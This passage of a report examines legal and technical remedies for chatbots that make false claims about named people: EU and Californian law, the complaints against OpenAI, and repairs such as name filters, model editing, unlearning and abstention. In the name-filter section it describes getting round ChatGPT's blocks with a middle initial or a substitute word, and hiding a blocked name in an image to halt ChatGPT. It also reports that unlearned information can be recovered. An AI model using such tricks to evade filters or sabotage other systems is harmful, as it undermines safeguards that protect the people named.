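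### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. As of early December 2026 it had not changed the law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart that month. According to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, the talks there paused after a split in the largest group, the centre-right EPP.

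The Commission's proposal would have affected the dispute about models most directly by changing the definition of personal data. Under the change, information would not necessarily be personal data for one company just because someone else could identify the person. A developer could then have argued that a model was not personal data for that developer. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the change after European regulators warned that it would considerably narrow the concept of personal data.

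The member states did support a new article, numbered 88bis in their text, on processing personal data in the context of AI. noyb argues that the article would automatically make nearly all such processing lawful, and that the safeguards the Council mentions, such as the right to object, would apply without it. Even if noyb is right, the article concerns only whether a company may process data. The company would still have to keep the pharmacist's data accurate, so she would keep her right to rectification. Erasure could become harder to obtain, because it would be harder for her to argue that the developer had trained on her data unlawfully.

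The Commission also proposed letting controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. If the final law includes this, developers will probably invoke it against people who use Article 15 to collect evidence for a defamation lawsuit.

### California's right to correct

Of the US states, California has the law closest to the European rules. Since 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let residents ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information it holds about them. The business must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to correct it, taking into account the nature of the information and the purposes of the processing. As in Europe, the person doesn't have to prove fault, harm or that anyone read the information. The law covers only businesses above certain size thresholds, which the leading AI developers easily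 exceed.

California has also legislated on whether an AI model can contain personal information, a question that divides European regulators. Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. Like the EDPB's Opinion, the law looks at what people can get out of a model, but it doesn't require a case-by-case inquiry into extraction. It still doesn't clearly cover a criminal conviction that a model invents, because a developer could argue that it doesn't "maintain" a claim its model makes up on the spot, and that the bill was about information that went into the model.

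California's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, such as court records and material from widely distributed media. If a newspaper wrongly reported that a man in Fresno had a conviction and a chatbot repeated this, the developer could argue that the exclusion applies. It could hardly argue this if no one had reported a conviction. The right to correct therefore seems to protect people better against invented claims than against repeated errors, much as Section 230 does.

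In California, a person's word that information is wrong may be enough to establish the error if the business is not the source of the information and has no documents to support it. A developer whose model invented a conviction has no such documents, but it would have some difficulty arguing that it is not the source, so this rule may not apply. The business may delete the information instead of correcting it if deletion does the person no harm. But residents can demand deletion only of information the business collected from them, which excludes most of what a model learns from the web and everything it invents.

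The statute is weakest on enforcement, because it lets individuals sue over certain data breaches but not over a refused correction. The man in Fresno would have to rely on the state's privacy agency or its attorney general. A developer might also object that an order to change what a chatbot writes about someone restricts speech, which would raise the First Amendment questions that American courts have so far avoided in the defamation cases.

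## What has become of the complaints to regulators

As of early December 2026, no European regulator appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's false statement about a person breaches the GDPR's accuracy principle. People have filed complaints about ChatGPT in Poland, Austria and Norway. The Austrian and Norwegian complaints are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead authority for OpenAI, which has its main EU establishment in Dublin. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court annulled the fine because the DPC should have handled that case as well.

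### Requests to correct a biography

In early 2023 Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his own biography. ChatGPT gave the wrong title and date for a 2020 paper it credited to him, and listed several articles he had not written. His lawyer, Gawronski, described what followed in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023). On 27 March Olejnik asked OpenAI to correct the text and tell him what data it held about him. The company first replied that it had dealt with the request by blocking answers to questions containing his name. In April it wrote that it could not change the sentence he had flagged, but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name. This is a poor remedy for a researcher who wants people to find his work, because it hides his real papers along with the false attributions.

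Olejnik complained to the Polish regulator, UODO, in August 2023. He asked it to make OpenAI correct the data, answer his questions fully and hand over OpenAI's written assessment of the risks to people's data. UODO announced an investigation that September. It expected a difficult case because OpenAI was outside the EU and the technology was new. In the announcement, quoted in Moody's *Poland Opens GDPR Investigation into ChatGPT and OpenAI amid Mounting Privacy Concerns*, UODO also noted that every controller must process accurate data. In May 2025 UODO's president said that a decision would come within weeks, according to Newman's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (2025), but none has come to light since.

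Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded noyb, got much the same answer from OpenAI. noyb's April 2024 complaint concerned an unnamed public figure for whom ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong dates of birth instead of replying that it lacked the information. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. It said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as his name, but only by blocking everything else about him.

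Schrems had also made an access request, and noyb says the reply disclosed nothing about the data OpenAI processed, their sources or their recipients. Without knowing the sources, he could not tell whether ChatGPT had repeated someone's mistake or generated a guess, as DeepSeek did with Adam Kalai's birthday.

noyb asked the Austrian regulator to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, to enforce the access request and to impose a fine. The regulator tried conciliation in May 2024 and warned that it would send the case to Ireland if this failed. OpenAI wrote to Schrems again in June, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the regulator concluded that the case was not Austria's alone, and by 20 January 2025 it had reached a complaint-handling unit in Dublin. The case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025, and no ruling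 is known to have followed.

### The false murder story

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The answer was that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons. The age gap between the sons in the story was also close to the real one, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025).

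Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Datatilsynet, the regulator in Norway, a country outside the EU that applies the GDPR. Noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until it produced accurate results about him. It also wanted OpenAI to restrict its use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

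OpenAI told reporters that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with web search, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but argues that the false data may remain in the system. Web search does not change what a model learned in training, so the same model might still invent a crime with search turned off. noyb also points out that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, which could bring the story back. In its view, Holmen can't be sure the story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

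Nobody outside noyb is known to have reproduced the accusation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions unresolved* describes failed attempts with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. noyb says that other users' accounts produced the accusation too, but it has shared no evidence of this and has released only a screenshot of the answer, not the full conversation. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder, so a mix-up like the one about the court reporter Martin Bernklau seems unlikely.

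The failed attempts to reproduce the answer prove little, because ChatGPT had gained web search by then. Fred Riehl couldn't reproduce the accusation against Mark Walters even a day later. The missing conversation is a bigger gap in the evidence, because Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name. Those searches produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect", noyb told the BBC. The group acknowledged that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer, although it told The Decoder that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off.

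If Holmen had mentioned Trondheim or his sons earlier in the conversation, ChatGPT could have copied those details from him. Otherwise, it either learned them in training or guessed correctly, which is not too hard for Trondheim, one of Norway's largest cities. The murder story is false either way, so the full conversation would probably not affect whether the output was inaccurate. It could affect the remedy, though, because fine-tuning makes more sense if the model consistently connects Holmen with a murder than if it makes up a different story each time.

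noyb tried to keep the case in Norway. It complained only about OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office had no real say over the language model. A LinkedIn search had found just 22 employees there, most of them in sales or customer support. Olejnik's lawyer had made a similar argument in Poland, citing the French regulator's 2019 decision to fine Google itself because Google's Irish company lacked the power to decide how to process the data.

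The argument did not keep the case in Norway. According to noyb's case log, the DPC was the lead authority for Holmen's complaint by 30 June 2025. The log still listed the case as pending on 24 November 2026, 20 months after filing. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published that October, also places the complaint in Ireland.

### How the one-stop-shop works

The GDPR's procedure for cross-border cases is called the one-stop-shop. A person can complain to the regulator in their own country, and that regulator checks whether the company has an establishment in the EU. If the company has none, each national regulator can investigate on its own. If it has one, the regulator of the country with the main establishment normally becomes the lead authority. The main establishment is usually the company's EU headquarters, unless another EU office decides why and how to process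 the data.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others get two more weeks to object. If it does not, the EDPB settles the dispute by a vote, normally within a month or two. The lead then issues the final decision, but a decision to reject a complaint is issued by the regulator that first received it, so that the complainant can appeal in a local court.

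These deadlines apply only once a draft exists. The GDPR sets no time limit for the investigation, and the regulators must first agree on which of them is in charge and pass on the file. An EU regulation adopted in late 2025 will generally limit investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex cases, but it applies only from 2027, probably too late for the complaints about ChatGPT.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC) *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch complaint that regulators took almost a year to put to OpenAI. Someone had asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of their data, including anything used for training, and complained to the Dutch regulator on 4 October that year. The file reached the DPC in Dublin on 2 April 2024, and the DPC first wrote to OpenAI about it on 25 September. OpenAI replied 21 days later.

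The complainant was still dissatisfied. OpenAI explained that its training data was not indexed by person, so it could search for a specific identifier, such as an e-mail address, but could not find every passage that mentioned someone. It had found no instance of the complainant's address, and it promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. The DPC asked the complainant to say if this was unsatisfactory and received no reply. Irish law then allowed it to treat the complaint as settled and withdrawn, which it did in spring 2025.

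The DPC therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI's answer met the legal standard. Irish law requires the DPC to consider early on whether the parties are likely to settle. A settlement can get someone their data faster than a formal ruling, but it leaves the next complainant without a precedent. Schrems and Holmen are less likely to let their cases end this way, since noyb represents them and wants a ruling.

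### Italy's order and the annulled fine

On 30 March 2023, before OpenAI had a recognised establishment in the EU, Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily barred the company from processing Italian users' data. Its reasons included the lack of a legal basis for training, the absence of age checks and the inaccuracy of ChatGPT's information about people. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age verification, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

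The Garante got less on accuracy. When ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, OpenAI agreed to let people have false information about themselves erased, but said that correcting it was not yet technically possible. Olejnik had received nearly the same answer that month.

The Garante fined OpenAI much later, on 2 November 2024. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists the violations the Garante found. OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis, had not properly informed people how it used their data and had failed to verify users' ages. It had also failed to notify the Garante of a data breach in March 2023 and to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet.

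The list contains no breach of Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, so even if the fine had been upheld, developers would not have learned from it how accurate a chatbot's statements about people must be. The Garante had sent Ireland its documents on infringements it considered ongoing, and these may have included its concerns about accuracy.

OpenAI challenged the Garante's decision on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, after considering only the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. OpenAI had set up its Irish company in March 2023, and the DPC formally recognised that company as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante imposed the fine nearly nine months later.

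The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB advised that if a company sets up its main establishment in the EU during a case, the case moves to the lead authority unless a regulator has already issued a final decision. The opinion described this as a problem "mainly" with continuing infringements, and the court took "mainly" to mean that completed ones were included too. The court also objected that, under the Garante's approach, a regulator would have to decide what kind of infringement had taken place before anyone knew whether it was allowed to decide the case.

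The judges did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, and they split the legal costs because the question was new. ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up the Italian allegations. In March 2026, the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal because it was waiting for the court's reasons. ADVANT Nctm's analysis of 17 June mentions no appeal, and it is unclear whether the Garante has filed one since.

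The ruling could also affect Poland. In May 2025, UODO's president was still planning a Polish decision on OpenAI, although ADVANT Nctm writes that other regulators had already sent their files on the company to Ireland, leaving Italy to act alone. An Italian judgment does not bind Polish courts, but the EDPB's opinion covers Poland too, so OpenAI could challenge a Polish decision on the same ground.

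### Who gains from having one regulator

Critics see the Italian case as evidence that a company can choose its regulator after trouble has started. noyb calls OpenAI's Dublin company "probably just a pro forma office" that lets OpenAI benefit from the DPC's inaction. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* presents the decision to make the Irish company the controller for European users as an attempt to reduce friction with regulators. ADVANT Nctm, which advises businesses, calls the choice of country and the speed of recognition a "strategic lever for risk management".

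The move was lawful, and a large company has ordinary reasons to open an office in Dublin. But it spared OpenAI a court ruling on the Italian allegations, at least for now, and the transfers added months to complaints that were already slow. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article noted in March 2026 that Italy's was the only final decision any European regulator had issued about ChatGPT's launch period. It also recalls someone from another country's regulator saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that its own decision was ready and would appear soon, but that decision had not appeared by March 2026.

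There is a strong case for having one regulator decide complaints about a product like ChatGPT, because the same model answers users everywhere in Europe. Suppose the Polish regulator ordered OpenAI to correct a biography, the Italian regulator ordered it to delete the same one, and the Norwegian regulator accepted a name filter. OpenAI could perhaps run a separate filter for each country, but it could hardly train a separate model for each. A company without an EU establishment faces this risk of parallel cases. Even when there is a lead authority, other regulators can object to its draft decision and take the dispute to the EDPB.

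The DPC is more active than noyb suggests. It fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority that year, 43% more than in 2024, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The EDPB's *Register of final one-stop-shop decisions* lists about 1,600 decisions from across Europe. But the DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, an increase of 45%. The Law Society of Ireland's *'Unprecedented' caseload for data watchdog* (2026) reports that the DPC's chair, Des Hogan, said many complainants had used AI, which made their documents longer and more complex.

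The critics seem right to object to delay and to moving a case partway through, but their objection to having a lead authority seems weaker. Firm deadlines, and a rule that the first regulator finishes a case it has already investigated, would address much of their complaint without requiring 30 separate rulings.

National regulators can still impose temporary measures in an emergency and handle cases that substantially affect people only in their own country. A false story about a private person in Trondheim might seem to fit the second exception, but noyb's complaint did not rely on it. The Court of Rome found that no exception applied to the Italian case.

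### What Ireland has done about chatbots

The DPC has intervened several times over AI, mostly over training data. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with output filtering, better notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using European users' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

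None of this produced a ruling on false statements. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X in February, but it concerns sexualised images made with Grok. On 4 December 2026 the regulator announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) that it was talking to several global technology companies about AI agents and model training.

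The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers the regulator's AI work from 2021 to 2025, has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. Much of that work consists of voluntary talks with companies before they launch a product. These talks could lead a company to add safeguards on naming people before its chatbot accuses anyone, whereas a fine would come years later. But the public rarely learns what the regulator asked for, and a complainant like Holmen can't rely on those requests.

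### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no general federal right to accurate personal data. The closest counterpart to the European investigations was an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the agency had sent to OpenAI. The FTC asked about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about real people, and about what OpenAI had done to reduce that risk. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told a congressional committee that the agency had heard of libel and "flatly untrue things" in the output of such products. Sam Altman said OpenAI would cooperate.

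It was never clear that the law covered these statements. A deception case would be easiest if OpenAI had misled its users about ChatGPT's accuracy. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show that a practice causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid, and that the harm isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Turley could not have avoided the accusation against him, but he was not acting as OpenAI's customer when ChatGPT made it. OpenAI would probably have argued that defamation law covers such harm.

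The FTC does not appear to have announced any charges, settlement or findings from the inquiry. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the agency may have closed this one without announcing it.

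## How a false statement about a named person can be corrected

A developer that wants to obey a court order or a rectification request still has to find a way to change what its product writes. Suppose the pharmacist in Lyon whom a chatbot falsely described as convicted of selling opioids is named Marie Martin, a name many other French women share. The developer can block her name, check answers before users see them, alter the model, or train it to decline questions about people who rarely appear in its training data.

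Whichever repair it picks, it should measure how often the accusation appears before and after, by asking about her several hundred times in different wordings each time. If a share p of answers still contains the accusation, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 1% and n = 300. So if 300 answers are free of the accusation, it is fairly safe to conclude that fewer than one answer in 100 still contains it, but the rate could still be one in 1,000.

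### Blocking the name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped with an error message and ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood and Turley had complained publicly about ChatGPT's false accusations against them. Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicised his requests that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from using his personal information. ChatGPT could still write the name Mark Walters, although he was suing OpenAI at the time.

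Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had never complained. He asked OpenAI why it had blocked his name and described the answer in an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). The company told him that it used a patch from early 2023 to block a tiny number of names because of privacy requests or persistent hallucinations. It had spot-checked several professors' names around that time and apparently found fabrications about him. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block. Turley told 404 Media, for its article *Not Just David Mayer*, that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

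A name filter is ordinary software that compares the model's text with a list and stops the answer when it finds a match, without changing the model. The blocked names did not stop answers in OpenAI's programming interface, which other businesses use to build products. ChatGPT could also discuss Zittrain if the answer included his middle initial or replaced his name with "banana".

For Marie Martin, the developer would add one line to the list, which takes almost no work. Answers that use her exact name would then leave out the accusation, but also her pharmacy's address and her professional qualifications. When Zittrain asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. An answer about "Marie C. Martin" might still include the accusation.

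The filter would also block every other Marie Martin. As Ars Technica pointed out, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Outsiders can also use blocked names to sabotage ChatGPT. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in faint type in an image of a maths problem, which made ChatGPT stop without an obvious reason. A website owner could try the same thing to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

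Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* concludes that hard-coded blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats but are neither scalable nor sensible. That criticism seems right for permanent blocks, especially on common names. A block that lasts a few days while staff examine a serious accusation is easier to defend. Because a block can also affect people who share the complainant's name, a test should include questions about them as well as about her.

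### Checking answers and correcting sources

A more precise method is to have software compare a draft answer with web pages before the user sees it. The software splits the draft into claims and looks for a passage that supports each one. If it finds nothing to support the conviction, it deletes the sentence or has the model write another draft. LG München I faulted Google for not making this comparison.

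The checker can also be wrong. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett trained a small model to check whether a document supports a sentence. The small model and GPT-4 both had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on supported and unsupported sentences) of only about 75%, though the small model cost roughly 1/400 as much. Newer models probably do better.

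*Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (Malwarebytes, 2026) cites a New York Times analysis that found AI Overviews accurate about nine times in ten. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong. If the sources contradict or fail to support all 100, a source checker that is right 75% of the time on both correct and wrong answers would catch 75 of the wrong ones and miss 25. It would also flag 225 of the 900 correct answers. Checking only sentences that accuse someone of misconduct would avoid most of these false flags, since few answers contain such a sentence.

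Besides comparing an answer's wording with a report, the checker has to establish that the report is about the person in the question. A report that a Marie Martin in Lille was convicted fully supports the sentence "Marie Martin was convicted", even if the question is about a different Marie Martin. Her age, town or profession might show whether she is the same woman. If the report gives none of these, the safe course is to leave the conviction out. Tests should therefore include real people who share a name but have different histories.

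Sometimes the source itself is wrong. If a local newspaper printed the false conviction, a correction there helps with every search engine and chatbot that reads the page again. Marie Martin should ask the newspaper for one before doing anything else, since asking takes little effort. But if the model invented the conviction, there is no page to correct. A public denial could make things worse by putting her name next to the word "opioids", much as Turley's denial ended up among Bing's sources for the accusation against him. A plain professional page with her qualifications and workplace is probably safer.

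A correct web page also does little for readers who never open it. Malwarebytes cites a Pew Research study in which the click rate on ordinary search results fell from around 15% to about 8% when an AI Overview appeared. Malwarebytes also notes that an Overview can be wrong even when the page it links to is right. The model may still repeat the accusation when a user turns web search off.

### Editing one fact

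Knowledge editing changes a small part of the model so that it answers differently about one subject. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

ROME starts by finding where the model retrieves a fact. The researchers give the model an unfinished sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal values as it predicts "Seattle". They run the sentence again with random noise added to the name "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal value from the first run. If restoring a value brings "Seattle" back, that value matters for the fact. The most important values tended to be in the model's middle layers, at the last word fragment of the subject's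 name.

Each of these layers contains a table of numbers, the matrix W, which turns an input vector k into an output vector v. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that represents the subject and v as the stored information about it. To change a fact, they compute the subject's key k\* and search for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer. They then replace W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

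When Ŵ is multiplied by k\*, the fraction reduces to v\* − Wk\*, which added to Wk\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, so the formula gives the change that least disturbs the layer's outputs for those keys. An edit takes seconds on suitable hardware, whereas training a large model from scratch takes months. In one example, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and used that location when answering related questions.

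The method suits the pharmacist's case poorly. It replaces one answer with another, such as Paris with Rome, but the correct answer about her is that she has no conviction. The developer could train the model to say she "has no criminal record", but readers would wonder why a chatbot volunteered this about a pharmacist. If the model invents a different crime each time, there may be no stored fact to find. ROME also computes the key from the name, so other women called Marie Martin have nearly the same key, and the edit would apply to them too, including any who really have a conviction.

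Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer where tracing locates a fact in a model is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit to change that fact.

Edits can also damage a model's other facts about the same subject. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tests whether a model draws the right conclusions from an edit and leaves unrelated facts unchanged. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it to 100 edits about well-known subjects. After successful edits, two conventional models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, scored only 41% to 65% on questions about the subject's other attributes. The scores cover different subsets of edits, so they don't show which model is better. They suggest that a developer who edits out Marie Martin's conviction should check that the model still gives her correct town and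 profession.

A popular chatbot might need thousands of such edits. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta et al., 2024) reported that repeated editing with ROME and a related method gradually eroded earlier edits and other abilities, then suddenly ruined the model. The developer also has to redo every edit when it trains a new model, because the new model has different weights.

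### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if the developer had never trained it on certain text. In a simple version, the developer reverses ordinary training on that text, which makes its words less probable, and trains the model further on other text to try to preserve the rest of what it learned.

Pratyush Maini, Zhili Feng and colleagues built *TOFU* (2024), an early benchmark for removing information about people from a trained model. They used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all of them. They then tested methods for removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors were fictional, the team could train a second model without the removed ones and compare the results with it. None of the methods came close to matching this second model while keeping the original model useful.

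That standard also explains why deleting training data does little to correct an invented conviction. If no document mentioned a conviction, a model trained without such documents would be the same model and could invent the same crime. Deleting everything about Marie Martin might make the problem worse, since the model would have even less to base an answer on. Unlearning is better suited to cases where newspapers wrongly reported a conviction and the model memorised it.

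Even then, the information may come back. Companies often compress a model before offering it to users through quantization, storing each number in four bits, which allows only 16 values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) calculates that unlearning typically changes each number in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by about 0.000001, while neighbouring values after compression are about 0.00084 apart. If the numbers are evenly spread between those values, only about one in 840 rounds to a different value after unlearning, so compression undoes nearly all of the change.

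Estimates of how much removed knowledge returns after compression vary widely. *Forgetting That Sticks* cites a 2025 conference paper that reported recovery of up to 83%, and *QUAIL* (2026) likewise found that compression could restore 80% or more of the knowledge supposedly removed from a model. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven removal methods on data that included TOFU and Wikipedia biographies. Compression to eight bits did no harm, but compression to four bits brought removed content back. No method removed content thoroughly while also keeping the model useful and resisting compression.

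Newer techniques narrow the gap by making larger or better-placed changes. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that removal was much more durable, with the model about as useful, on a benchmark of news and books. Private details may behave differently from general knowledge. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), compression brought back little of the removed information about individuals, such as addresses, but the researchers could still recover it from the scores the model gave to possible next words. Ordinary chatbot users don't see those scores, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can.

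Further training can undo unlearning as well. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) removed a set of facts from models and then retrained the models on some of those facts. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. Rewording the question is a simpler test, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) notes that carefully designed prompts can recover information that seemed to be gone. A developer that claims to have removed the false conviction should therefore test the compressed version that users get, with many wordings, and repeat the test after every update.

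Unlearning also makes a model less accurate on related subjects. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of removing hazardous biological knowledge from a Llama model. All eight lowered its accuracy on other topics, especially those closest to the target. The experiment did not test knowledge about people, but if the same holds there, removing a false claim about a pharmacist could make answers about her colleagues or her pharmacy less accurate.

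### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train the model not to guess about people like Marie Martin instead of correcting each false claim. In a method called R-Tuning, researchers asked a model questions with known answers, then trained it to express certainty about the ones it got right and doubt about the ones it got wrong. Another approach rewards a correct answer most, an "I don't know" less and an error least. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers significantly without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

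Two models with equal knowledge can differ greatly in how many people they misdescribe. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of subjects correctly. Gemma invented content for 58.67% of subjects and Llama for 30.00%, because Llama abstained more often (on about 31% of subjects, compared with less than 3% for Gemma). GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the benchmark's questions, but *KGHaluBench* warns that this much abstention can severely limit a model's usefulness.

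The SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues give a rough estimate of the tradeoff: abstaining reduced GPT-5-mini's correct answers by about a quarter and its errors by nearly three-quarters. That tradeoff is worth making for accusations of crime, but less so for a question about which school someone attended.

Abstention can fail when a name seems familiar. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism in Claude that declines questions by default and switches off when the model recognises a well-known name. Artificially activating the features for a known name made Claude invent a chess career for a man it otherwise declined to describe. The paper suggests the same error can arise naturally when a model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. A common name like Marie Martin could well cause this error.

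Unlike the other repairs, this one protects people who have never complained. But it guarantees nothing to any particular person, so the developer still has to test the answers about Marie Martin separately.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs its own chatbot can change it for all users at once. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), people keep copies on their own computers. Copies of Gemma still worked after Google withdrew the model from its website. The developer can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it or stop people from training the old one further.

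Name filters and output checks are programs separate from the model's weights, so each business that offers a downloaded model has to add its own. The effects of abstention training are in the weights, but anyone with a copy can train them away. Zittrain expects that if many open models are in use, people will find it harder to correct a bad answer in one place but will also give any single answer less authority. That loss of authority may help a politician more than a pharmacist who needs to persuade one employer that an answer is false.

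### How to ask for a correction

Four large developers offer procedures for this, although their promises are modest:

| Developer | How to ask | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Privacy portal or e-mail | To consider a correction or removal in light of the law and what its models can technically do |
| Google (Gemini) | Help Center, or "Report legal issue" in the menu below an answer | A way to use any legal right to correction |
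| Anthropic | Contact the company with details of the answer | Reasonable effort, which may not succeed |
| xAI | Correction request | Reasonable efforts, with a similar warning about technical complexity |

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* has the most detailed instructions. Marie Martin would need to send proof of identity, links to the chats and precise reasons, but would not need an account. OpenAI weighs accuracy against factors such as her role in public life and the public interest in the information. It states that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so she should attach an extract from her criminal record. Not investigating is reasonable when two newspapers disagree, but much less so when ChatGPT invented the claim and an employee could search for the supposed trial.

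If OpenAI agrees to a request, it stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, so correcting a false answer from another company's chatbot may require a separate request to that company.

Google (2026) lets people start a request directly from the Gemini answer they object to, so they don't have to reconstruct it later. Anthropic asks for screenshots, the prompt and any web addresses in the answer. It says it has limited ability to find text about a particular person because it doesn't link training data to individuals. Its promise of "reasonable effort" appeared in its *Notice On Model Training* (2024) and was still in its privacy policy in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The same site recorded xAI's clause in July 2026.

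OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in their instructions to complainants how they will correct a false statement or test the correction. If her request succeeds, Marie Martin should therefore repeat her question with different wordings and with search turned off, and keep dated copies of the answers.

### Which repair meets which demand

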